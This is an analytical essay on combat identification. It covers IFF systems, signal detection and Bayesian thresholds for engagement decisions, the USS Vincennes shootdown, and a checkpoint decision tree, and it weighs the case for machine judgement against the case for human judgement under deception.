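# Human and Machine Judgement in Combat Identification under Sparse Information and Deception

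## Identifying friend and foe as a decision under uncertainty

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or still unknown, in time to act on the answer. The object may be an aircraft on a radar display, a vehicle in a thermal sight or a person at the far end of a street. People and some automated systems make this decision, often within seconds and with little information, while an opponent tries to mislead them.

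American joint doctrine defines combat identification as achieving an accurate characterisation of a detected object, "sufficient to support an engagement decision" (U.S. Air Force, *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*). The identification therefore need not be certain, and what counts as sufficient depends on the consequences of an error. The British definition is wider. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* (Dean and Handley, 2006), a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, quotes a doctrine that combines target identification with situational awareness (knowing who is where) and with tactics and procedures. The doctrine aims to make weapons more effective and to reduce casualties from friendly fire, and much of the difficulty arises because these aims conflict.

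Dean and Handley break the judgement into detection (is anything there?), classification (what is it?), identification (whose is it?) and action, and add that these need not come in order. In their example, an observer narrows a contact from vehicle to armoured vehicle, to tank, to T-72, and finally to Polish T-72. The earlier steps leave allegiance open because many armies use the same Soviet-designed tank. Observers also make mistakes at the very start, as in the 1991 Gulf War, when some mistook two buzzards on a water tower for sentries in a lookout post.

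Responsibility for identification varies with the setting. In air defence, operators use a logic tree to label each track (a sensor system's record of one detected object) as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The joint force commander normally delegates the authority to assign these labels separately from the authority to fire. In American practice, a short-range air defence crew may make its own decisions about drones and cruise missiles, but a sector headquarters or higher normally makes decisions about enemy aircraft. Some systems, including the Patriot missile battery and ships with the Aegis combat system, can assign an identity automatically. On land, a single vehicle commander or forward air controller may make the whole judgement, or the pilot may if no controller is present.

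### What friends carry and what any object gives away

Only some cues need the object's cooperation. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, distinguished three kinds of new identification systems that the American military was developing: those that exchange queries and answers, those that use radio emissions or sound, and those that share positions.

The best known query-and-answer system is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. It dates from the Second World War, when radar displays showed every aircraft as the same blip. An early British set amplified the radar pulse and sent it back, so that a friendly blip grew longer. In modern IFF, an interrogator, usually working alongside a radar, transmits a coded challenge. A transponder on the aircraft replies, and the operator matches the reply to a radar track by its direction and timing. In Mode 4, NATO's secure military mode for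 decades, the challenge carries a code that changes daily, and the transponder stays silent if the challenge fails a cryptographic check. The transponder also delays its reply by an amount that depends on the challenge, which makes it hard for an eavesdropper to locate the aircraft. NATO countries began moving to a newer encrypted mode, Mode 5, around 2016.

A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, unless the transponder is spoofed. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because many harmless objects don't reply either. A transponder may have failed or hold the wrong code, or an ally may fly with incompatible equipment. Light civil aircraft may carry no transponder, and many small friendly drones, which look similar or identical to the opponent's, have none either. A crew may also have switched its transponder off to avoid being tracked. In the Second World War, British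 engineers built Perfectos, a device that triggered the transponders of German aircraft so that British fighters could home in on the replies. Once German crews understood this, they used their transponders far less.

So IFF, despite its name, sorts objects into "friend" and "don't know". Military planners have long worked on that basis. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all four American services, treats Mode 4 as the primary means of identifying friends, but is about what to do when Mode 4 does not work properly. It advises changing the identification rules, relying more on data links, redrawing the zones in which each weapon may fire, and putting more weight on the procedures aircraft follow when returning to their own side.

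A missing marking or position report does not prove that someone is an enemy. Allied forces wore identification markings on D-Day, and coalition vehicles carried thermal panels in Iraq. Systems such as the American Blue Force Tracker put friendly positions on a shared map, but a blank spot may still hold a friend who has no device or has moved since the last update. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in its *Twenty-First Report*, thought the time needed to collate position reports would limit the use of such systems for positive target identification.

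Other cues are available whether or not the object cooperates, including its speed, height and course on radar, its heat, its outline, the sound a submarine makes, and the radio and radar signals it emits. An operator or a program compares these with a reference library. Air forces also judge aircraft by their behaviour. They assign corridors, heights and times to their own aircraft, presume a track is friendly if it keeps to them, and may presume it is hostile if it departs from them and nothing else identifies it. They sometimes extend one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, which risks attacking a friendly aircraft or sparing an enemy one.

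All such cues describe what a thing is or does, and allegiance has to be inferred from them. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, warns that friendly, neutral and enemy forces will increasingly use similar or even identical equipment. When they do, even perfect recognition of a vehicle's type is almost no help in determining whose it is.

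### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, can describe such judgements. Suppose each track yields some amount of evidence for hostility. Hostile tracks yield more on average, but the two groups overlap, so an airliner that strays off course can look more hostile than a careful attacker. The judge picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and labels every track above it hostile. A hostile track is a hit if it falls above the criterion and a miss if it falls below. A friendly or neutral track above the criterion is a false alarm.

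Two separate properties of the judge then determine the results. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie for this judge, whatever the criterion. The usual measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. A judge with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.56. A judge who calls every track hostile never misses and has no sensitivity whatever. Moving the criterion only trades one error for the other. To reduce both at once the judge needs better sensors, better training or more time, which is to say more sensitivity.

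A hit rate alone therefore does not measure skill. Even with the false-alarm rate as well, we can't tell how far to trust the word "hostile", because that also depends on the base rate, the share of hostile objects among those the judge assesses. Suppose the judge just described, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, assesses 100 tracks, of which 5 are hostile. On average, the judge will call 4.5 of the 5 hostile tracks hostile, along with 9.5 of the other 95. Only 4.5 of the 14 alarms, or 32%, are right, which is far fewer than most people would expect on hearing "90% accurate". If 50 of the 100 tracks were hostile, the same judge would produce 45 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 90% of the alarms would be right.

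The same reasoning applies to a missing IFF reply. Suppose, for illustration, that every hostile track is silent and that only one in ten of the others is. The same 100 tracks would then include 14.5 silent ones, 5 of them hostile. An operator who treats silence as proof that a track is hostile would be wrong about two times in three.

This also helps in interpreting published figures on friendly fire, which measure something different. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) cites American historical research that attributes 10 to 15% of casualties in operations to friendly fire. It also cites an analysis of British army exercises, which found that about 12% of ground engagements could involve friendly fire. The exercise figure is a share of engagements, the same kind of measure as the 68% of alarms that were wrong in the example above. Calculating a false-alarm rate instead would require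 knowing how many friendly units the troops looked at and correctly left alone.

The casualty figures are even harder to interpret, since they depend on how dangerous the enemy was. Dean and Handley report that friendly fire caused nearly 80% of British combat losses in the 1991 Gulf War, and 17% of American combat casualties. They attribute these high proportions largely to a one-sided war in which Iraqi forces inflicted few losses. They also note that armed forces did not routinely record near misses the way air traffic authorities do. Nobody can compute soldiers' false-alarm rate in combat from such records. The rate is also hard to measure in the field. Bryant's project planned a field evaluation of its model of the soldier's judgement but dropped it because no exercise allowed enough experimental control. The comparisons between people and machines therefore rest mostly on laboratory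 tasks and simulations, along with a few well-investigated disasters.

### How much evidence is enough

The right criterion depends on the base rate and on what each error costs. The evidence itself enters as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observed cues are if the object is hostile than if it is not. Write p for the probability, before looking at the cues, that the object is hostile. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is hostile after the cues are the likelihood ratio times p/(1−p). Firing risks the cost of a false alarm, and holding fire risks the cost of a miss. Firing has the lower expected cost when

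likelihood ratio > ((1−p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If 5 in 100 tracks are hostile, (1−p)/p is 95/5, or 19. If the two errors are equally harmful, engaging makes sense only when the cues are more than 19 times as probable from a hostile object as from a non-hostile one. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1.9.

An alarm from the judge in the example has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, which is 9. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, that is not enough to justify firing, even though the judge is a good one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the same evidence is more than enough.

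A judge who passes on the strength of the evidence, and not merely a yes or a no, can do better by setting the criterion where the costs require it. Under the textbook assumption that evidence for both groups follows bell curves of equal width, the same sensitivity gives these results for 100 tracks with 5 hostile:

| Likelihood ratio required before saying "hostile" | Hostile tracks called hostile (of 5) | Other tracks called hostile (of 95) | Share of alarms that are right |
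|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 42% |
| 19 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 79% |

The strict criterion misses nearly half of the hostile tracks. If both kinds of error count equally, it still makes the fewest errors of the three, about 3, compared with 10 for the loosest criterion and 5 for a judge who never fires. But few commanders of a ship under missile attack would count them equally.

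Commanders shift the criterion mostly through rules of engagement. American doctrine allows a commander facing many aircraft and cruise missiles at once, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, to accept less certain identification and a higher risk of friendly fire so that fewer attackers get through. Dean and Handley draw the trade-off as two crossing curves. As the rules tighten, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to enemy fire rise, and total losses are lowest somewhere between the loosest and tightest rules. They call the picture idealised, and add that the rules only guide a decision that ultimately depends on the tactical situation and the person making it.

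Caution also limits what weapons can do, even when no enemy gets through. During NATO's 1999 Kosovo campaign, British troops could use their Rapier air defence missiles only in self-defence, for fear of hitting allied aircraft. The Ministry of Defence estimated that the system worked at 25% of its capability as a result, according to Public Finance's *How friendly fire puts weapons out of action* (2002).

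The harm from a mistaken identification is also hard to quantify. In 1991 two American A-10 attack aircraft destroyed two British Warrior armoured vehicles and killed nine soldiers. Dean and Handley judge the loss insignificant in purely military terms but its political effect huge. Officers told them that the tempo of British units dropped overnight and that trust between the allies suffered, though Dean and Handley found no documents to confirm this. On this account, the harm from a false alarm includes both the deaths and the hesitation it causes among those who hear about it.

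Expectation enters the rule through its other term, p. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) describes a pilot who is briefed that only enemy forces are north of a river, and who then fires too early at the first vehicle seen there. If the pilot takes p to be 0.95 and the two possible errors are equally serious, the threshold is 1/19, and firing is the better choice even on cues that favour a friend by ten to one. This reasoning is correct given the briefing, but the briefing may be wrong.

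Greitzer and Andrews believe that expectation played a major part in two friendly-fire incidents. They rely on press accounts, so this is a reasonable interpretation but not an established one. Near Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, a Marine captain gave two A-10 pilots blanket approval to attack an area, unaware that dozens of Marines were in it. Ten Marines died, but Iraqis were also firing at them, and investigators could not distinguish wounds caused by the A-10s from those caused by Iraqi fire. Near Kandahar in 2002, an American fighter pilot mistook gunfire from a Canadian exercise for fire aimed at aircraft and killed four soldiers.

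Expectation can also do harm by changing how a person reads the cue itself. A pilot who reads an ambiguous outline as an enemy vehicle because they expect the enemy has counted their prior belief twice, when a sound calculation would count it once. Dean and Handley include this effect in their simulation of a single decision maker, where a strong bias increases the evidence needed to overturn the starting belief. They report that they had not yet validated or calibrated the model.

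Bryant describes a similar process for the individual soldier. Cues that suggest hostility raise the soldier's arousal, cues against it lower it, and the soldier treats the contact as hostile once arousal crosses a personal threshold. The starting level of arousal resembles the base rate in the rule, and the threshold most closely corresponds to a criterion. Training and past experience shift the threshold, but so do fear and fatigue, which should play no part in weighing consequences. Experiments generally supported the model as a framework for further study.

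Better equipment may not reduce false alarms either. Dean and Handley suggest that troops who trust their identification aids might take more risks, as drivers are said to do in safer cars, and use the improvement to fight more effectively. In the terms used here, their sensitivity would rise but they would also lower their criterion, leaving friendly fire about where it was.

### Few cues, noisy cues and cues an opponent has chosen

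Three quite different things can make the evidence poor, and they call for different remedies.

One is scarcity. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 9 leaves the judge in the example 32% sure. If a second cue with a ratio of 3 arrives, and its errors have nothing to do with those of the first, the two multiply to 27 and the probability of a hostile track rises to 59%. That is why "unknown" is a proper answer: it leaves the question open while someone closes the distance, turns another sensor on the object or calls headquarters. But each of these takes time, and the object may be a missile. (Whether reports from several sensors really are independent is a problem of its own in sensor fusion.)

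With noise, the judge has a cue, but haze, distance or a poor sensor blurs it. Repeated looks help if their errors are independent. Averaging n such looks raises sensitivity (d′) by a factor of √n, so four looks give twice the sensitivity of one.

Neither remedy works well when an opponent has chosen the cues. Four looks at a good decoy give four consistent reports of a tank, which make the judge more confident in the same error. An opponent who has studied the judge can also shift the two overlapping groups that signal detection theory treats as fixed. A hit rate from last year's trials then no longer applies.

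The American scholar Barton Whaley divided deception into dissimulation, which hides what is real, and simulation, which shows what is false. Draping a net over a gun is dissimulation, while setting up an inflatable gun is simulation. In terms of the likelihood ratio, dissimulation makes a hostile object less likely to produce the cues that used to identify it, which usually leads to a miss. Simulation makes harmless objects more likely to produce those cues, which usually leads to a false alarm, such as a missile fired at a decoy. Many deceptions do both, as when an attacker flies the profile of an airliner to hide a hostile identity and show a civilian one.

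Camouflage that protects a unit from the enemy may also make it harder for friendly forces to find and recognise it, as Dean and Handley note. A defender who fears friendly fire will demand more evidence before shooting, so an opponent can sometimes succeed without passing for a friend, just by remaining unidentified for longer than the defender can safely wait.

People who accept that identification is a decision under uncertainty still disagree about who should make it. Some think machines judge better because a program can combine many cues in a fraction of a second and apply the same criterion to every track. Others favour human judgement because a person can recognise a situation that no designer foresaw and ask why an opponent would want a particular cue to be seen. The common compromise is for a machine to propose an identity and a person to check it before anyone fires.

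## The case that machines judge better

People who favour the machine argue from four premises. A fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the cues are the same. Fear, fatigue and the desire for revenge don't affect it. It gives each cue the weight its designers chose. A computer can finish the calculation in the seconds available. "Machine" is a loose word here, because much of the evidence concerns rules that fit on a card and that a soldier could follow without a computer.

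### What a fixed rule gains

An operator who sees two identical tracks an hour apart and calls only the first one hostile has added noise to the evidence. A program working from the same cues adds no noise of this kind. In the textbook model, noise with a standard deviation s times that of the evidence reduces sensitivity from d′ to d′/√(1+s²). The judge with 90% hits and 10% false alarms had a d′ of 2.56. If that judge adds noise with the same spread as the evidence (s = 1), d′ drops to 1.81, which gives about 82% hits and 18% false alarms. With 5 hostile tracks in 100, the share of alarms that are correct then falls from 32% to 19%.

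The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for the wider argument in 1954, when he compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas usually did as well or better. William Grove and colleagues later pooled more than a hundred such comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology, and reached a similar conclusion, though the experts did better in a minority of studies. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, argued that the formula need not be a very good one, since adding up the relevant cues with equal weights often works well. On this view, experts know which cues matter but combine them poorly.

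Doctors at a Michigan hospital sent about 90% of patients with intense chest pain to the coronary care unit, partly because patients were more likely to sue for too little treatment than for too much. *Tying up loose ends* (Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel, 2014) describes a reconstruction of the hospital's data in which a short series of yes-or-no questions caught more of the real heart attacks than the doctors had and raised fewer false alarms. The questions were better than the doctors at telling heart attacks from other conditions, an improvement that a change in the doctors' caution alone could not have produced.

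Simple rules also perform well compared with more complex statistical methods. In *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, Keller and Katsikopoulos review a test on 20 datasets in which each method had to pick which of two options ranked higher on some measure, such as which of two schools had more dropouts. A rule that used only the first cue that distinguished the options was right 76% of the time, the same as linear regression, while weighting all cues equally was right 69% of the time. In a follow-up with much less data, equal weighting did best on the smallest samples. That is encouraging for combat identification, where records of real attacks are scarce, although these tests did not include human judges.

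### Fear and speed

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, and so has a reason to fire early. A robot can wait for stronger evidence, at the risk of being destroyed if it waits too long. A miss therefore counts as less bad in the rule for setting the criterion. With 5 hostile objects in 100 and a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold was a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If only a robot is at risk, and losing it is a tenth as bad as killing the wrong person, the threshold rises to 190.

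The argument works for robots that protect only themselves. A gun at a checkpoint protects the soldiers behind it and a ship's missiles protect its crew, so a computer that waited too long to fire either would endanger the same people as a human operator who did. A person controlling an unmanned vehicle from a safe distance can also wait without risking their own life. Much of the benefit therefore comes from moving people out of danger, whether a person or a machine then makes the judgement.

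Still, feelings seem to do harm at checkpoints. An average of one Iraqi civilian a day died at a coalition checkpoint between 2006 and 2007, according to Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*. The article summarises research by T. Gregory, who studied 154 declassified incident reports and concluded that soldiers' feelings and racial assumptions, along with the written rules, influenced their decisions to use lethal force. The study does not show how many of those civilians a calmer judge would have spared.

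The premise about speed is easier to support. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, report that American units using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets by computer vision, needed only twenty people to match the output of an Iraq war targeting cell with a support staff of more than two thousand. This comparison measures output and staffing, and they give no accompanying rate of mistaken identity. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* that optimists also expect speed to help soldiers stay within the laws of war, because armed forces that can keep up with the pace of fighting can better control what they strike.

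### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. Tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the flight second by second, so investigators could compare the system's data with what the crew believed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments by General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

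The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civil aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on the boats, which threw books and loose equipment onto the floor of the combat information centre. An operator had labelled the airliner's track "unknown-assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast.

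About three minutes after the radar first detected the aircraft, the identification supervisor announced that it was sending Mode II, code 1100. Mode II is a military transponder mode, and the crew associated this code with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending only Mode III, code 6760, which civil and military aircraft can both use, and Aegis recorded no other signal from it. The supervisor had used a separate interrogation set, whose range setting did not follow the track automatically. Fogarty concluded that he had left the range set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the set could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

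The error about altitude came later. Captain Will Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a console operator, then began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending, although the tapes show it climbing steadily until the missiles hit.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitudes that crew members remembered (feet) |
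|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling; 7,800 |

The 7,800-foot figure was a real reading, taken as the airliner fell, 33 seconds after the first missile struck. At least one operator remembered it as the altitude before the strike.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he gave most of his attention to the gunboats. His air-warfare adviser passed on reports that the aircraft was descending but did not check the console in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. The captain's large screens could not display altitude. When one officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

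Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist to explain how the crew could contradict its own instruments. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14, he unconsciously distorted later data to fit. In effect, he would have counted his prior belief twice. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty allowed for simpler mistakes. The coordinator might have confused altitude with range on his display, or read out only the shrinking range, which others took for altitude.

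The crew's version also reached the public. Crowe at first described an aircraft diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty's findings later contradicted him, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude and transponder code correctly, but the crew had to infer what the aircraft was. The case is often told as one in which people overruled a machine that was right, and Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. The US Department of Defense investigation does not support that account. The ship's radar operators could not tell the size of a contact, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell what type of aircraft it was following. People assigned the track's identities,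 first "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

Whether a rule working from those measurements would have spared the airliner depends on the rule. A rule that gave heavy weight to a steady climb would probably have held fire, but one that fired on any unidentified aircraft within 20 miles would have killed the passengers sooner, because Rogers had announced that he would engage at that distance and then waited, partly because his ship had detected no fighter radar. Fogarty thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the system's data alone, and Crist believed that the last report of a descent may have been decisive. Crowe disagreed. He argued that without the F-14 report, the track would still have been an assumed enemy, closing on the ship from a military airfield and ignoring its warnings, and the captain would have had to treat it in the same way. An attacker could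 also send a civil code to hide its identity.

Some people also judged the aircraft correctly. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two operators recalled judging it to be a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Their captain judged it no threat, citing its course relative to his ship, what an F-14 could do against ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him. Even so, the correct judgements on the Sides make it hard to treat the error on the Vincennes as typical of human judgement. The error may have more to do with how people judge in the middle of a gun battle.

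### Three questions at a checkpoint

Keller and Katsikopoulos used records of past incidents to test a rule for another common problem, deciding whether a vehicle driving towards soldiers carries a suicide bomber. NATO guidance in Afghanistan listed five steps, from shouting a warning to destroying the vehicle, but did not specify when soldiers should move from one to the next. The researchers coded 1,060 reports, published by WikiLeaks, of incidents at checkpoints, convoys and patrols between 2004 and 2009. In 1,053 incidents the occupants were harmless, and the soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians. The other seven were successful suicide attacks.

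Their rule is a decision tree with three questions:

1. Does the vehicle have more than one occupant? If so, treat it as non-hostile.
2. If there is only one, is the driver obeying the signals to slow down, stop or move away? If not, treat the vehicle as hostile.
3. If the driver is obeying, is there any other sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat the vehicle as hostile, and otherwise as non-hostile.

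The reasoning behind the first question is that suicide attackers are valuable to an insurgent group, so it has little reason to use two in one car. The researchers drew up the tree from military literature and interviews with German instructors and combat veterans before they obtained the incident reports, so they did not fit it to them. In 84% of the harmless incidents, the tree gave an answer after the first question.

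| Harmless vehicles | Number | Vehicles the tree calls hostile | Casualties the soldiers caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| One occupant, not complying | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| One occupant, complying, no other sign | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| One occupant, complying, other sign | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 1,053 | 78 | 204 |

Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that the tree would have cut civilian casualties from 204 to 78, a reduction of more than 60%. But the estimate counts one casualty for each of the 78 vehicles that the tree would have classed as hostile, and assumes that soldiers would have hurt nobody in the other 975. Soldiers would still have had to stop many of those, perhaps with warning shots, which the researchers accept even for vehicles classed as non-hostile. In the reports, 733 incidents that went no further than a warning shot produced 33 casualties. At that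 rate, the 975 vehicles would add about 44 casualties, for a total of 122 and a reduction of 40%. The figure of 78 could also be too high, though, because soldiers had injured or killed only 13 people in the vehicles that the tree would have flagged. In their companion paper on checkpoint trees, Keller and colleagues warn that, in general, a decision aid looks better than it is if its designers ignore what people do after the classification.

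Timing is another difficulty. The researchers say all 1,053 vehicles failed to comply at some stage, yet the table lists 89 lone drivers as complying, presumably because they obeyed a later signal. A soldier who asked the second question after the first signal might have called all 163 lone drivers hostile. Soldiers also wrote the reports afterwards, when they could know how many people had been in the car. To count the occupants from a distance, soldiers may need the telescopic or infrared sights that Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest.

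The data also don't show the tree's hit rate. All seven bombers were alone, but the reports don't record whether they complied or showed other signs. The tree would have missed a lone bomber who obeyed every signal and matched no intelligence report. Even if it had caught all seven, only 7 of its 85 alarms, or 8%, would have been right.

### When the rule is wrong, or the opponent knows it

The soldiers in these reports were already very consistent. When a vehicle did not comply, they moved to a higher level of force in 1,020 incidents, repeated a step in 29 and gave up in 4. They also stopped escalating whenever the driver complied. In effect they followed a fixed rule, which led to 204 civilian casualties and stopped none of the seven attacks. The tree adds a better cue, the number of occupants, which came from people with combat experience.

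A designer also has to choose the base rate, which the program would then apply consistently. There were at least two to choose from in the Gulf in 1988. In the month before the shootdown, American ships challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, which makes an unidentified aircraft look very likely to be military. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week that July, and Bandar Abbas alone had ten civilian flights scheduled for the day of the shootdown.

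Learning the checkpoint rule from data would not have helped, because too few attacks were on record, with too little written about them, for Keller and Katsikopoulos to build a usable statistical model. A model trained only on the harmless incidents would classify every vehicle as harmless, and adding the seven attacks would make it classify every lone driver as hostile.

This is a serious problem for the argument from Meehl and his successors. Their studies mostly concern settings where the past resembles the future and nobody is trying to defeat the formula. A failing heart does not alter its symptoms to get past the doctor. Even the military success that Keller and Katsikopoulos cite has this character: a similar tree found all the unexploded munitions among 216 objects at a site in Alabama, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Old shells do not adapt to the search, but insurgents who learn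 the checkpoint rule can put a second person in the car. In the Gulf, Iraqi aircraft on missions against shipping had followed civil air routes, so any rule that cleared aircraft for keeping to an airway would have cleared them too. (Paint can fool some trained image classifiers as well, even when the opponent does not know the rule they have learned.)

Defenders have good replies to some of these objections. People's habits are also predictable, and people have their own biases when the evidence is thin. A bomber could exploit the soldiers' reliance on compliance by slowing down when told to, which is why the tree includes a third question. Gaming a rule can also require more attackers. If every car bomb needs two attackers instead of one, the same number of insurgents can mount half as many attacks.

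Commanders can also inspect a rule before anyone relies on it. Keller and colleagues show that the same three cues, in the same order, make four different decision trees, depending on which answers end the questioning. Each tree has a different balance of misses and false alarms, so a commander can choose the balance openly and apply it at every checkpoint. Soldiers left to judge for themselves each set their own balance, and nobody can tell in advance what it will be.

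But a better rule helps only if it affects what people do. The adviser on the Vincennes had the correct altitude on his console and did not look at it. Dobos and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets watch filmed encounters and decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels imitating those of an image-recognition program. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, whether they were right or wrong. Letting the rule decide, as someone convinced by the case for machines might propose, is a much larger step than letting it advise. Studies of school dropouts and chest pain give little support for that step against an opponent who adapts.

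When asked about a second attacker in the car, Keller and Katsikopoulos answer that the tree can change to fit the new data. Someone would first have to notice that the opponent had changed tactics. With seven recorded attacks in six years, the statistics would take a long time to show the change, and until then the tree would keep classifying every car with two people as harmless.

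## The case that people judge better

People who favour human judgement think that the ability to bring in facts from outside a rule matters more than consistency when an opponent is trying to deceive. For example, a rule that treats every car with two occupants as harmless would also clear a lone bomber with a shop dummy in the passenger seat. A soldier might notice that the passenger never moves, even though nobody who wrote the rule thought of dummies. He can then ask why a driver would want to appear to have company, and he may have heard that a bomb went off at the next checkpoint an hour ago.

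*Artificial Intelligence* (Jatho and Kroll, 2022), an essay by an American naval officer and a computer scientist, applies the argument to target recognition. They answer General Mike Murray, who could not imagine an algorithm failing to beat a gunner who had to recognise 90% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards. They reply that flash cards test only part of a gunner's work. A gunner also works out why something in the scene might be a target, has a rough sense of how unsure he is, and copes with scenes unlike any he has seen. A classifier applies patterns, and it still gives an answer when none of them fits.

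Some of their evidence was already out of date. They wrote that people are far better at reading images spoiled by rain, dirt or lost data. But Robert Geirhos and colleagues, whose 2018 experiments the essay cites, had reported in 2021 that the best new models beat people on most such tests. The essay's point about reasons still holds, because even a perfectly sharp picture of a tank may not show which side it is on.

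### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who made the classic case for formulas, also described the best-known exception to it. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would now disregard the formula, because the broken leg is decisive but too rare an event for the formula's designer to have included.

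Meehl did not think the broken-leg example supported the clinicians, because a broken leg is easy to establish and its effect is beyond dispute, whereas clinicians tended to see exceptions in much weaker facts. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for exposing errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, known for studying its successes, published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They point out that the formulas in Meehl's roughly 20 studies used only part of the information the clinicians had, and still predicted better in almost every study. Any benefit the clinicians got from the extra information was smaller than what they lost through inconsistency and other errors.

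Whether overriding a rule pays depends on how common real exceptions are. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule is right in every ordinary case and wrong in every exceptional one. A person who may override it notices 90% of the exceptions, but also sees an exception in 5% of the ordinary cases. Out of 1,000 cases:

| Real exceptions | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors by the rule alone | Errors with the person overriding |
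|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 50 | 52.5 |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 200 | 60 |

The person makes five times as many errors as the rule when there are 10 exceptions, but fewer than a third as many when there are 200. They make the same number of errors when a little over 5% of cases are exceptions.

In a hospital, exceptions arise by accident and mostly stay rare. In combat, an opponent who knows the rule will look for situations in which it fails and create them on purpose, so exceptions may rise from 10 in 1,000 cases to 200. This is the best reason to doubt that Meehl's results carry over to combat. But an opponent can also change the other numbers. If good concealment means that the person notices only 20% of the exceptions, overriding the rule gains nothing even when there are 200 of them, because the 40 correct overrides are offset by 40 mistaken ones.

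Some of the evidence for formulas has no bearing on this argument. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test scores and built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves, which is strong evidence that people are inconsistent. But the clinicians saw only the test scores, so they had no chance to notice a decisive fact that the models lacked.

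### How experienced people decide

The US Navy funded research on decisions under stress because the Vincennes had shot down the airliner. Thirty researchers who studied firefighters, naval officers and nuclear plant operators at work met in 1989 to compare findings, and their field became known as naturalistic decision making. Klein had already interviewed commanders of fire crews, expecting each to weigh up two possible actions. In *Sources of Power*, he quotes a commander who said, "I don't make decisions." Most of the commanders he interviewed had considered only one action.

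Klein calls what the fire commanders did recognition-primed decision making. The commander recognises a familiar kind of situation and thinks of an action that usually works in it. He then imagines carrying it out. If it seems to work, he does it. If he sees a flaw, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't easily fix it, he considers the next most plausible action in the same way. He takes the first workable action rather than looking for the best one. Collins's review of the book, *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, reports that Klein's team found this pattern in about 80% of the fire commanders' decisions. Collins also notes that time pressure ruins the play of chess novices but barely affects masters, who often think of their best move first.

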